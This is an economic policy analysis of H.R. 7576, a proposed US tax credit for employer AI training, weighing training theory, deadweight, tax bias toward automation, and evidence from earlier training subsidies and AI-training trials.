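It is not enough for the employer to pay workers less than they produce. An employer that kept $5,000 of every worker's output, trained or untrained, would gain nothing from training them. The gap has to widen as workers learn more. In symbols, an employer adds training until

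c′(τ) = f′(τ) − w′(τ)

where τ is the amount of training, and c′, f′ and w′ are the increases in cost, output and pay from a little more of it. In Becker's competitive market, pay rises as fast as output, so the right side is zero and the employer pays for no general training.

Pay can lag behind output for several reasons. It is hard for workers to change jobs and for employers to replace them, so the two sides split the gain. Other employers may not know what a worker has learned, and so may not offer her its full value. General skills can also be worth more in combination with specific ones. Knowing how to use a piece of software, for example, is more valuable when an employee also knows what her division is trying to achieve.

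### Why they may still train too little

The $2,400 course is worth $3,000 in total but only $2,000 to the employer, so the employer will turn it down. The worker would gain the other $1,000, so if she contributed $500, both would be better off. But she may not have the money, and lenders are wary of lending against future earnings. She may also doubt that she will get the training she pays for. An employer could cut her wages in exchange for promised training and then give her ordinary work, and a promise of advice and practice is hard to enforce in court.

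The poaching argument is older than Becker's theory. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1912 that employers would train too little because trained workers can leave for companies that paid nothing toward their training. *State-level policies to incentivize workplace learning* (Negoita and Goger, 2020) still lists the fear of poaching among the reasons American firms underinvest.

Poaching can justify a subsidy only when the new employer also pays the worker less than her skill is worth. In a fully competitive market, the new employer would pay her the full value of her skill and gain nothing by hiring her. But if it raises her pay by $1,000 and keeps $2,000 of the value of her skill, much of the benefit goes to a company that had no part in the decision to train her. Acemoglu and Pischke point out that better loans would not solve this problem.

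A 30% credit could. It would cut the cost of the $2,400 course to $1,680, which is less than the employer's $2,000 gain. (Corporate tax shrinks the cost and the gain in the same proportion, so it does not change the comparison.)

The same credit could pay for training that is not worth its cost. Consider a $4,000 course on a company's own system that raises output by $3,000, all of which the employer keeps. The employer would normally not buy the course, because it would lose $1,000. If the government pays $1,200 of the cost through the credit, the employer gains $200 instead. The case for a subsidy is therefore much stronger for general skills than for skills specific to one employer.

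The government must also be able to check the amount and quality of training. Otherwise, Acemoglu and Pischke warn, an employer may provide the same training as before and treat the subsidy as "simply a windfall gain". That is a serious risk under H.R. 7576, which sets almost no conditions for in-house courses. Accreditation would make checking easier, but it could also weaken some employers' reason to pay for training. They pay partly because other companies cannot see the skills it produces, and a certificate would make those skills visible.

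### Which AI skills are general?

All of the bill's examples of accredited training teach general skills. A worker who can write good instructions for a chatbot, interpret data or explain how machine learning works can use those skills at thousands of companies. Skills used in only one industry are also general if several employers in it want them. A radiographer who learns to check an AI system's reading of a scan could use that skill at another hospital with similar software.

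Specific AI skills relate to one employer's systems and rules. A worker might learn which customer records the company's AI assistant can search, or when an AI-drafted insurance decision needs a manager's approval. The in-house part of the credit would cover this training on the same terms as training in prompt engineering.

Many courses mix general and specific training. An insurer that introduces its own AI claims assistant has to teach staff how it works, and may teach general prompting in the same session. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) presents a model in which the chance to provide specific training leads an employer to invest in general skills as well. If so, companies that build AI into their own systems need a subsidy least, and small firms whose staff use the same public chatbot as everyone else need it more.

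AI tools also change quickly. If a skill is out of date in a year, other companies have little time to poach the worker, but her employer also has little time to recover the cost of training her.

### Does the tax code favor machines over people?

Supporters of training credits also argue that the tax code favors technology over workers. In the announcement of the rival Investing in American Workers Act, Senator Mark Warner said the code "rewards companies for investing in machines and software" but does too little for investment in people (Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, *Congressman Krishnamoorthi, Senator Warner Introduce Bill to Help Workers Adapt*, 2025).

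Before July 2025, the rules on deductions treated wages more generously than most equipment. Sharfuddin (2025) acknowledges this in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement*, though she argues in detail that the tax code now favors machines. A tax law passed that month largely removed the difference. It permanently allows businesses to deduct the full cost of qualifying property in the first year if they acquired it after January 19, 2025 (IRS, 2026). BDO's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Expands 100% Depreciation Expensing Opportunities* confirms that this includes computer software.

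| What the company pays for | When it can deduct the cost | Federal credit |
|---|---|---|
| Most equipment and purchased software | At once | Usually none |
| Research in the US, including software development | At once | Research credit |
| AI training for staff | At once | None now; 30% under H.R. 7576 |

Research gets better tax treatment than training. The 2025 law restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, as PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025) explains, and companies can also claim the research credit. They must reduce the deduction by the amount of the credit, according to Plante Moran's *OBBB restores expensing of domestic Section 174 R&E costs* (2025), much as employers would under H.R. 7576. Warner's comparison therefore holds for a company that develops new software, but not for one that only buys a robot or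 a chatbot subscription.

The IRS ruling of 1996 sets no dollar limit on an employer's deduction for training. In later advice, the IRS even let a company immediately deduct the cost of training a workforce for a new division. Some critics nevertheless say that the code limits the deduction. Palagashvili (2026), in *AI and the American Workforce*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, said businesses can deduct equipment in full while training is "capped at $5,250 per employee". That figure limits what a worker can receive tax-free under one type of employer plan, not what the employer can deduct.

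The critics have a point about workers who retrain for a different occupation. Above $5,250, the IRS generally exempts only work-related training, and Sharfuddin notes that education doesn't count as work-related if it qualifies someone for a new trade. Say an employer pays $12,000 for a warehouse clerk to become a data analyst. If the employer has a qualifying plan, the first $5,250 is tax-free, but the other $6,750 would normally count as pay. A clerk in the 12% tax bracket would owe about $810 in income tax and $516 in payroll tax on that amount. H.R. 7576 would give the employer a credit if the course qualified, but it wouldn't change the clerk's tax bill.

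### Taxes on work and automation

The claim of bias has more support when the comparison includes the taxes workers pay. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the effective tax rate was between 25.5% and 33.5% on labor, compared with about 10% on software and equipment in the 2010s and 5% after a 2017 tax law. Employers can deduct both wages and machines, but wages are also subject to payroll and income tax.

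Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this difference leads companies to automate tasks that machines do only slightly more cheaply than people, so workers lose those tasks for little gain in productivity. In their model, replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best mix of taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by about 4%. They add that heavy taxes on labor discourage people from learning skills.

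The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, disputes this. Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* cites other estimates that put taxes on labor only slightly above taxes on capital in 2018. It also argues that deducting equipment immediately just gives it the same tax treatment as wages. *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, by his colleague Muresianu, adds that most long-lived assets still get worse tax treatment than wages.

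The estimates by Acemoglu and colleagues compare taxes on labor with taxes on capital, not training with machines. If they are right, taxing work less would be a more direct remedy than a training credit. A credit for AI training would lower the cost of employing people only while they were learning, and it could make AI software a better purchase, because trained staff would get more out of it.

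### Paying for training that would happen anyway

The main objection to the credit is deadweight, the part of a subsidy that pays for training employers would have provided without it. The company in the earlier example spends $400,000 on training and receives a $120,000 credit. If it would have spent $200,000 anyway, the government pays $120,000 for $200,000 of extra training, or 60 cents per extra dollar. If it would have spent $360,000 anyway, the government pays the same amount for only $40,000 of extra training, or $3 per extra dollar.

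The general formula follows from the same steps. Let S be total spending on credited training, c the credit rate and n the share of the spending that is new. The government pays c × S and gets n × S of new training, so

cost per extra dollar of training = (c × S) ÷ (n × S) = c ÷ n

For half of the training to be new, employers would have to double what they spend:

| Share of credited training that is new | Increase in employers' spending | Cost per extra dollar at a 30% credit |
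|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | $0.60 |
| 30% | 43% | $1.00 |
| 10% | 11% | $3.00 |

Below 30%, the government would spend less by buying the extra training itself, if it could get the same quality at the same price. These figures fall once we count the deductions that employers would lose. For corporations paying the 21% rate, 60 cents becomes 47 cents and $3 becomes $2.37, ignoring the ordinary deduction for the extra training.

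Deadweight is a transfer to employers and their owners. The government has to fund this through taxes or borrowing, and the money does nothing for workers who would have had the training anyway.

If the $2,500 cap applies to each worker separately, it would limit what an employer could collect for expensive training it already provides. But when an employer already spends enough on a worker to reach the cap, the credit would give it no reason to spend more on her, and the full $2,500 would be deadweight. An incremental credit like the one Fitzpayne and Pollack proposed would avoid much of this waste.

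### Don't companies already train their workers?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Congress wants to retrain workers for the AI economy* argues that companies are already solving the problem. The institute, a think tank that favors limited government, points to Meta's $115 million program, which trains electricians, welders and other tradespeople in five weeks and guarantees every graduate a job at a Meta data center construction site. It also cites a $5 million Ford program that includes school workshops and scholarships. In its view, companies that depend on scarce skills have good reason to teach them and can react faster than Congress.

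The institute was responding to a different proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, which included grants for AI-literacy curricula and a new research hub at the Labor Department. Its point about speed applies less to H.R. 7576, which would mostly let employers choose their own courses. Its examples are also poor comparisons for H.R. 7576, because neither program teaches existing office or factory staff to use AI.

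Meta's program still fits poorly with the simplest argument for a subsidy, because electricians can work almost anywhere and Meta is therefore paying for general skills. It is consistent with Acemoglu and Pischke's theory, which predicts that employers will pay for some general training but less than would be worthwhile. Two large programs cannot show whether employers are paying for enough.

Negoita and Goger studied a California program that reimburses employers for approved training. In a survey of 673 participating employers, 55% of large companies offered training in basic computer skills, compared with about a third of small ones. The survey does not describe small firms in general, because all of these employers had joined a training program. Some small firms may also have had less need for such courses, but Negoita and Goger think a lack of resources may be part of the reason for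 the gap.

In interviews, large firms typically said they used the state's money to supplement training they already provided, while small and midsized firms more often said it helped them set up a formal training system. This suggests that large employers would be the most likely to claim the credit for training they would have provided anyway, but H.R. 7576 would offer them the same 30% credit as other employers.

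## Have earlier subsidies made employers train more?

Whether a training credit is worth its cost depends on how much of the training would not have happened without it. The United States has never had a national credit for AI training, so the closest evidence comes from state grants, state tax credits and European subsidies. Some of these programs offered more money than H.R. 7576 would, and most set stricter conditions.

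### Grants to firms in 18 states

Almost every US state gives employers grants to train their workers. *Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap?* (Dillon, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 states that publish the names of the firms that received grants. The median grant was $1,000 per trainee and the mean was $2,240. Most states required employers to pay part of the training cost, typically half.

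The full sample contained 8,667 firms with grants and 1.7 million without. The firms with grants had 225 workers on average, compared with about 20 at the others. They also paid about $20,000 more per worker and were already growing faster.

To make a fairer comparison, Dillon and colleagues paired each recipient with one firm in the same industry that had received no grant. They chose the firm whose employment and online job advertising had been most similar over the previous five years, and dropped the roughly 10% of recipients without a good match. They then followed both groups for up to five years after the grant.

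By the fifth year, recipients employed about 15% more people than expected based on the comparison firms. The average recipient in the matched sample started with 144 workers, so this is about 22 extra jobs. Such a firm received about $150,000 over the five years, or roughly $6,800 per extra job. The extra workers may have come from other employers, however. Dillon and colleagues found no clear effect on total employment in local markets as a whole.

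After four years, the share of the firms' job advertisements that asked for a college degree had fallen by about 5 percentage points, and the firms were advertising relatively more office and sales jobs and fewer professional ones. Average pay per worker did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues suggest that the training removed a bottleneck, since a firm with better managers may be able to expand by hiring less skilled people. In the five states that published training plans, about half of the plans were mainly for professional skills such as leadership.

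They also argue that the grants paid for at least some training that firms would not have bought otherwise. Without that extra training, the recipients should have developed like their matched partners. Grants were also more common where many employers competed for the same workers, which supports the argument because the fear of poaching should hold back training the most in those markets.

But the study has no record of how much training firms provided before or after receiving a grant. It counts a firm as having trained its workers if it received one. A finding that the grants were not *purely* deadweight is compatible with deadweight of 20% or 80%.

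Firms also choose when to apply. A firm that has just won a large contract might apply for a grant and then hire people that it would have hired even without the training. Matching on past employment would not account for the contract. In about 40% of cases, firms said how many new hires they planned to train, and the average was 58, so some intended to expand before they received any money.

Dillon and colleagues reply that those hires would have come at the start of the grant, while most of the extra growth came later. That makes a one-time hiring plan an unlikely explanation, but a firm with good prospects could keep growing for years, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the firms would have grown anyway. The 15% effect is also surprisingly large for grants of this size, although they cite a Belgian study in which workers became 23% more productive after their employers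 trained them.

### Grants and automatic credits attract different employers

To get a state grant, an employer normally has to describe its training plan and estimate the cost in advance. Many programs also require a recognized credential, a raise for the trainees and a promise to employ them for some time. Dillon and colleagues expect firms to apply only when they have a large group to train and can handle the paperwork.

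These hurdles may reduce deadweight, since an employer with little to gain may not bother to apply. They also keep out small firms. The share of firms with fewer than 50 workers was nearly 50 percentage points lower among recipients than among other firms, even though several states say they want to help small businesses.

Under H.R. 7576, an employer would claim the credit on its tax return after the training, without having to plan anything new or show that it needed the money. A company that has run the same AI course every year would have as much reason to claim as one that started a course because of the credit. The results for grants therefore probably overstate how much new training an automatic credit would produce per dollar.

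Under a 30% credit, employers would still pay 70% of the cost before other tax effects. States typically ask employers to pay half, so the matching requirement is a smaller difference than it seems.

### What happened to training itself?

An older study of Michigan, *Are Training Subsidies for Firms Effective?* (Holzer, Block and colleagues, 1993), did measure training. The state gave grants to small and midsized manufacturers that were introducing new technology. Holzer and colleagues compared the recipients with firms that applied but did not receive a grant, which is a better comparison than most because both groups wanted to train. Hours of training rose sharply in the year of the grant, but the increase did not last.

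In *Do Government Subsidies Stimulate Training Expenditure?*, Görg and Strobl (2006) instead examined how much of their own money employers in Ireland spent on training. They found that grants led Irish-owned plants to spend more, but found no such effect at foreign-owned plants.

Employers' own spending is also a useful test for a credit. Under a 30% credit, it would rise only if more than 30% of the credited training was new. Above that share, the government would also pay less than a dollar for each extra dollar of training. The Irish-owned plants would pass this test, but American employers might respond differently to a tax credit.

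### England's Employer Training Pilots

The most direct evidence on deadweight comes from England. In the early 2000s, the government offered employers free or subsidized training for workers with few qualifications. The courses led to basic skills certificates or a "Level 2" qualification, roughly equal to good results in the exams that English pupils take at 16. Employers had to give workers paid time off to study, and the government compensated employers for that time.

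*The Impact of the Employer Training Pilots on the Take-up of Training* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2005) used workplace surveys to compare changes in training in eight pilot areas with changes in two similar areas without the program. This comparison kept a national rise in training from being counted as an effect of the pilots. Because employers do not always know their workers' qualifications, the study defined eligible workplaces in two ways.

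| Which workplaces count as eligible | Pilot areas | Would have trained anyway | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with low-qualified workers | First wave | 8.4% | 0.38 points |
| Those with low-qualified workers | Second wave | 8.2% | 0.71 points |
| Those with workers in low-skilled jobs | First wave | 8.3% | 0.64 points |
| Those with workers in low-skilled jobs | Second wave | 6.8% | 1.05 points |

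The figures are percentages of eligible employers that provided the kind of training the pilots paid for. Only the estimate of 0.64 points was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. The results for employees were similar. Without the program, about 19% of low-qualified workers would have had some training in the previous three months. The estimated increases ranged from 0.57 to 1.10 points, and none was statistically significant.

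Abramovsky and colleagues used these figures to make a rough estimate of deadweight. By August 2003, about 4% of eligible employers in the first-wave areas had joined the program. If every one of them had been new to this kind of training, the share of employers providing it would have risen by 4 points. The estimated rise was only 0.4 to 0.6 points:

- 0.4 ÷ 4 = 10% of the training was new
- 0.6 ÷ 4 = 15% of the training was new

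The other 85% to 90% was deadweight. The margin of error is wide because the pilots were small and the study covered their early years. Deadweight could have been as low as 65% if the true effect was near the top of the likely range, or 100% if there was no effect.

If only 10% to 15% of the training claimed under a 30% credit were new, the government would pay between $2 and $3 for each extra dollar of training, before counting lost deductions. This is only a rough guide, because the English estimate counts employers rather than money, and the researchers could not tell whether the pilots had replaced training paid for by employers or by other government programs.

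In a companion survey, most participating employers agreed that they would have provided the training anyway. Only about 14% of participating employers were ones the program considered hard to reach. Abramovsky and colleagues also found no significant difference between areas with more and less generous wage compensation, or between areas that offered 35 and 70 hours of time off.

Two government ministers, Phil Hope and John Healey, interpreted the results more favorably in the study's foreword, suggesting that employers might have spent the money they saved on more advanced training. That is possible, but the study did not test it. The government went ahead with a national version of the program in 2006 and promised to direct it toward the employers least likely to train.

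The pilots were more generous than H.R. 7576 would be, yet they seem to have produced little new training. This result may not apply to AI training, because employers may care more about AI skills than about basic qualifications. But stronger interest in AI would not necessarily make a credit more effective, because more employers would then pay for the training without one.

### A Dutch tax break that changed the timing of training

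A subsidy can also appear to increase training when it only changes the timing. The Netherlands once gave employers an extra tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. In *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training* (2004), Leuven and Oosterbeek compared workers just above that age with workers just below it. People aged 39 and 40 are otherwise much alike, so a jump in training at 40 would probably be due to the deduction.

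Workers just over 40 were 15% to 20% more likely to receive training than those just under 40, almost entirely because employers had postponed training for workers who were about to turn 40. Researchers who looked only at the older group would have mistaken these delayed courses for evidence that the subsidy worked.

H.R. 7576 has no age limit, but its yearly cap could have a similar effect. Suppose the cap applies to each worker separately, and an employer plans to put a worker through a $16,000 program in the fall. If the employer pays for all of it in one tax year, it gets $2,500. If it moves half of the program to January, it can claim $2,400 in each year, or $4,800 in total. The government would then pay nearly twice as much for the same training.

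The effect would be limited to expensive training, because an employer that spends less than $8,333 on a worker in a year would gain nothing by splitting the cost. The Dutch rule, by contrast, affected every course for a worker close to 40.

### Few claims in Virginia

In 1999 Virginia began offering employers a tax credit for 30% of the cost of retraining a worker, the same rate as H.R. 7576, with a cap of $200 or $300 per person. The Associated Press (2017) reported that only two companies had applied in the previous year and fewer than 100 since the credit began. The agency in charge said it had tried to publicize the credit, but businesses were still unaware of it.

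In 2018, the state's legislative auditors recommended ending the credit because it did not encourage businesses to retrain workers. They put the return at 12 cents for every dollar spent, according to the Associated Press. In 2019, the legislature replaced the credit with a slightly more generous one, which paid 35% of the cost up to $500 per worker, or $1,000 for workers who earned less than the state's median wage.

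The new credit was no more popular. Only five businesses received it between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, according to *Workforce and Industry Incentives*, a later review by the same auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). The state approved $860,000 in credits over that period, an average of $172,000 a year, although the law allowed up to $1 million. Businesses used only about $230,000 of the approved credits on their tax returns.

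The yearly amounts were small and erratic. In fiscal year 2022, the Virginia Department of Taxation processed six returns that claimed the credit, for a total of $7,738. Two years later, it processed four, for a total of $129,356.

JLARC does not report the size of the businesses, but at least some must have been large employers, because so few businesses claimed the credit and most of it went toward 2,678 registered apprentices. JLARC thinks the paperwork probably cost small firms more than the credit was worth. To claim it, a business had to get authorization from a state agency and then submit proof of enrollment and payment.

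The auditors suggest several other reasons for the low take-up:

- An apprenticeship costs an employer at least $5,300 in its first year, so even $1,000 covers less than a fifth of the cost.
- Many businesses may have owed too little state tax to use the credit, which they could not receive in cash and had to use within three years.
- State officials believed that some businesses had never heard of the credit and that others preferred cash or free services.

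JLARC estimated that the state recovered 4 cents in revenue for every dollar of the newer credit. That estimate is weak evidence of how much of the training employers would have done anyway, because it counted only lower business costs and sales by training providers, and left out any gain in pay or productivity from extra training. JLARC advised the state to let the credit expire in July 2025 and to consider an apprenticeship grant, which employers could use even if they owed no tax.

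H.R. 7576 would avoid some of these problems. Its cap is at least two and a half times Virginia's, employers would have 20 years to use the credit, and they would not need approval before claiming it. Employers also owe more in federal tax than in state tax. But the credit would still be worth nothing to an employer that never owed income tax, and the planned publicity campaign might not reach small firms any better than Virginia's did.

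### Washington and Georgia

Washington State had a similar experience with a more generous credit, which covered 50% of the cost of customized training. *2024 Tax Preference Review* (Whitaker, Lynn and colleagues, 2024) found that use had fallen 86% from its peak and that the effect on businesses was unclear. A business had to complete four steps with its training institution before it received the credit. The state's audit committee (JLARC) expected businesses to save just $34,000 over the two years from mid-2025. It still recommended that lawmakers extend the credit and that the state's community college board find ways to increase its use.

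Employers in Georgia have used their state's retraining credit, which dates from 1994, far more. The Fiscal Research Center's *Georgia Tax Expenditure Report for FY 2026* (2025) puts the credit's cost at $49 million in fiscal year 2024 and $52 million in 2026. That is more than 200 times what Virginia awarded in an average year. About a third of the cost comes from credits claimed against individual income tax, which suggests that many of the businesses are not ordinary corporations, though their size is unknown.

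Georgia has about a thirtieth of the US population, so a national credit used at the same rate would cost around $1.5 billion a year. H.R. 7576 has different terms, but Georgia's experience is a reason not to assume that few employers would claim its credit.

High take-up does not mean that the credit increased training. The Fiscal Research Center says it estimates only the cost of each tax break and does not test whether the break achieves its purpose. Without the credit, employers in Georgia might have provided all of this training or very little of it.

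H.R. 7576 would benefit from an exclusion like the one in the Georgia credit, which generally doesn't cover training on mass-produced software for tasks such as word processing, spreadsheets and email, except for workers who support the software or teach others to use it. Employers would probably teach these programs anyway because their staff need to know them. The same may soon be true of popular chatbots, but an employer could claim the proposed federal credit for a basic lesson in using one.

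### A British subsidy for AI training

The closest precedent in subject matter is a British pilot, the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) offered to pay up to half the cost of AI training at firms with fewer than 250 employees. Only firms in professional and business services, such as law, accounting and consulting, were eligible. DSIT set aside £6.4 million for the grants (*Flexible AI Upskilling Fund pilot*, 2024).

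Far fewer firms took part than the department expected, as DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026) shows:

| Stage | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that applied | 4,000 | 553 |
| Firms that won approval | 2,000 | 327 |
| Firms that claimed the money | No separate target | 181 |
| Grants paid | £6.4 million available | £381,096 |

The department spent about 6% of the grant money, or roughly £2,100 for each firm that claimed. It had planned a randomized trial to measure how much training the grants produced. The trial would have awarded grants to applicants at random and later compared those who received one with those who did not. The department dropped the trial because there were too few applicants to detect an effect.

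Of the approved firms, 43% had fewer than 10 employees and 36% had 10 to 49. But some small firms said they could not afford their half of the cost, or that the application took too much time for the money on offer.

Many firms were also unsure what training they needed or where to find it. Training providers had to have government accreditation, and some firms had chosen courses from providers without it. Others complained that the newest courses were the least likely to be accredited. Employers could face the same problem when buying outside courses under H.R. 7576, though the bill would let them train workers in-house without accreditation.

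Some of the low take-up was due to how the department ran the pilot. It extended the application period to August because demand was low, and some firms did not receive their grant agreements until October. They had to finish the training by the following March. By then some courses were no longer available, and some firms had already paid for the training themselves.

Evaluators from the research company Ipsos surveyed 73 of the approved firms. Only 41% said that access to extra funding was a reason for applying, while 89% wanted better access to AI training for their staff. 44% of the firms had already invested in AI training in the previous year. In a separate survey of 105 employees chosen for the training, 64% said they had received other AI training in the past 12 months.

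The samples are small, and the firms that answered were probably more enthusiastic than the rest. But in interviews, some successful applicants said they had planned to pay for the training anyway, and some unsuccessful ones later paid for it themselves. DSIT concluded that the fund had reached many firms that were already committed to AI training. Its evaluators have not yet published their estimates of the fund's effect on training and productivity.

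Firms applied to the pilot in 2024, and demand for AI training may have grown since. Higher demand would lead to more claims, but more employers would also be willing to pay full price without the credit.

### How far do the results apply to H.R. 7576?

None of these programs closely matches the bill. The table compares the main terms of those whose terms are clearest.

| Program | Form | What the government paid | Main conditions |
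|---|---|---|---|
| Grants in 18 US states | Grant, after an application | Typically half the cost | Often a credential, a raise and continued employment |
| Employer Training Pilots | Free or subsidized course | Some or all of the course cost, plus compensation for wages | Low-qualified workers studying for a certificate |
| Virginia's later credit | Nonrefundable credit, after approval | 35%, up to $500 or $1,000 per worker | Approved courses or apprenticeships |
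| British AI fund | Grant, after an application | Up to half the cost | Small and midsized firms in one sector, accredited providers |
| H.R. 7576 | Nonrefundable credit, no approval | 30%, up to $2,500 per worker | AI training; accreditation for outside courses |

The low take-up in Virginia, Washington and Britain is a poor guide to how many employers would claim the federal credit. Paperwork, short deadlines or small payments caused much of the low take-up, and the bill would largely avoid these problems. Large companies already have tax departments and training budgets, so they could claim the credit with little extra effort.

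The evidence of deadweight is more relevant. Employers in the English pilots and the British AI fund had to sign up before they received any help, and many would have trained their workers without it. H.R. 7576 would make it easier for such employers to claim. Deadweight would be 100% for any course that finished before Congress passed the bill, because a credit that did not yet exist could not have caused the training.

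The 18-state study gives the best reason to expect some benefit. If a lack of skilled managers kept those firms from growing, a lack of AI skills might hold back others. But the states chose, or at least screened, the projects they paid for, and many required employers to raise the trainees' pay.

The effect of H.R. 7576 would be harder to measure than that of a pilot, because the credit would start everywhere at once, leaving no areas for comparison. Researchers could instead compare employers that can use the credit with similar ones that cannot, for example for-profit hospitals with nonprofit ones. They would need data on how much AI training both groups provided before 2026, and the bill does not require anyone to collect it.

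## Does AI training help the workers who get it?

The sponsors of H.R. 7576 want the credit to make workers more productive and to protect them from being displaced by AI. Training that achieves one of these aims may not help with the other.

### Who uses AI at work, and who gets help with it?

The polling company Gallup (2026) found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports figures of 50%, 28% and 13% for February. Use is growing, but almost half of employees still use AI at work rarely or never.

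In the August survey, 49% of employees said their organization had adopted AI tools, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for using them.

Workers want more training than they get. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, draws on a national survey from November 2025. A sizable share of workers considered AI training important, but a sizable share of employers offered neither AI tools nor training. In a survey by JFF (2026), an education and employment nonprofit, workers said their employers gave them too little AI training. Many were learning from YouTube tutorials and their own experiments instead, and said good instruction was hard to find.

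AI use is concentrated among people who are already doing well. Daily use is 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the other industries Gallup tracks. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users are also more likely than other employees to hold good jobs already. In the New York Fed's 2026 survey of businesses in its region, more than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers used AI, but typically only a small share of their workers did (*Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs*, Liberty Street Economics, 2026). Small firms may be further behind on training, if AI courses follow the same pattern as the basic computer courses in the California survey.

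Less educated workers seem about as interested in learning to use AI as other workers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,174 adults, in which access to AI helped the less educated participants most. Afterward, the researchers offered the people who had worked without AI a tutorial and a chance to try the assistant. Of these, 61% of the less educated and 63% of the more educated were interested. People who volunteer for experiments may be unusually curious, but that applies to both groups.

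H.R. 7576 would not steer employers toward the workers who use AI least.

### Trials that separate training from access

Most experiments on AI at work cannot show whether training helps. In the usual design, described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), researchers encourage a random group of workers to use AI and give a second group no access to it. The difference between the groups measures the effect of the tool. Imas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?* cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, whose productivity rose 15% on average with an AI assistant. That result is a reason for an employer to buy the assistant, but it is not evidence on whether a class on using it is worth paying for. To measure the effect of training, researchers have to give both groups the same tool and train only one group.

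Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, tested the effect of AI training on 164 law students who took an exam on spotting legal issues. Some students had no AI, some had optional access to a chatbot, and some had the same access plus about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share who used the chatbot from 26% to 41%. Students with training scored 0.27 grade points higher than those with access alone, about a third of a letter grade. Access without training did not improve grades.

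A gain of 0.27 grade points is large for ten minutes of training. If the three groups were about equal in size, the training led only about eight more students to use the chatbot. Each of them would have had to gain about 1.8 grade points (0.27 ÷ 0.15), or nearly two letter grades, to account for the whole difference. Yet Chen and Bao's best estimate, which they acknowledge has a wide margin of error, is that the training worked mainly by getting more students to use AI, not by improving the work of those who would have used it anyway. Chance may have inflated the result, or the training may have helped students who would have used AI anyway more than the estimate suggests.

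*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, of 388 employees at the clothing retailer Gap. All of them had Copilot, an AI assistant sold by the researchers' employer, Microsoft. Half received standard training on Copilot's features and basic prompts. The other half learned to treat the assistant as a "thought partner" by giving it context, criticizing its answers and asking it to try again. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about Gap's use of AI, and an AI model graded the responses out of 20.

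| | Standard training | "Thought partner" training |
|---|---|---|
| Employees assigned | 194 | 194 |
| Employees who submitted a document | 123 | 87 |
| Average score | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Perfect scores | 76 | 67 |
| Perfect scores as a share of documents submitted | 62% | 77% |
| Perfect scores as a share of employees assigned | 39% | 35% |

The researchers had planned to compare average scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because 68% of the documents had received full marks, they then compared the share of submitted documents with full marks in each group, and the thought-partner group did better. But fewer people in that group submitted anything, and as a share of everyone assigned to each group, slightly more people with standard training got full marks. That comparison isn't fair either, since some people left early and the thought-partner group had just finished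 a more demanding exercise.

The trial held all of the standard training in the morning and all of the thought-partner training in the afternoon, so tiredness could have affected the results. Everyone received some training, so the trial cannot show whether either course was better than no training.

The earlier exercise suggests that instruction can hinder workers. Farach and colleagues told half of the pairs to discuss a plan on a video call and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. The other pairs could work however they liked. Of the 97 pairs in each group, 71 produced a document under the set procedure and 93 without it. Their average scores were 10.7 and 15.6 out of 22, respectively. Some pairs never connected for the call. The pairs given the procedure also worked in the afternoon, but Farach and colleagues calculate that the time of day could explain only a small part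 of the gap.

A trial at one of Europe's largest banks should provide better evidence on use. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026), registered in May, describes a plan to randomly assign about 10,000 employees to receive short AI training, emails encouraging them to use AI, both, or neither. The trial was due to end on October 31. Its main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools, which measures how much people use AI but not whether their work improves. Three of the researchers work for OpenAI, which benefits when customers use its products more.

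### What Danish employers' encouragement can and cannot show

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied a much larger group, about 25,000 Danish workers in jobs that AI chatbots can affect. Among workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots, 83% had used them, compared with 47% of the rest.

The 36-point gap does not establish that encouragement increases AI use, let alone that training does. Employers are more likely to promote chatbots where chatbots are most useful, so their staff might have used them anyway. Workers who already like AI may ask for training or choose employers that offer it. Encouragement also tends to come with other help, such as a paid subscription or clear permission to use AI with company documents, and any of these could raise use without any training. Gallup's finding that employees with supportive managers are 1.7 times as likely to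 use AI frequently has the same problem.

In Denmark, chatbots had raised productivity modestly but had barely raised pay or reduced hours, according to Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns*. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were much less capable, so the productivity gains may be larger now. Pay might still rise little, since it can lag behind output, as Acemoglu and Pischke argued.

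### Prompting, checking and redesigning work

The bill lists prompt engineering as an example of eligible training, but using AI well takes more than writing good prompts. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) defines competence with AI as the ability to write precise prompts and check the answers for accuracy, bias and relevance. In the paper's trial, people with more of this competence gained more from access to AI. The researchers assigned access at random, but not competence, so the more competent people may also have been better educated or more careful in general.

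Checking matters because AI can make work worse when people rely on it for the wrong tasks. Farach and colleagues cite research in which consultants did better with AI on tasks it could handle and worse on tasks it couldn't, and had trouble telling the two kinds of task apart.

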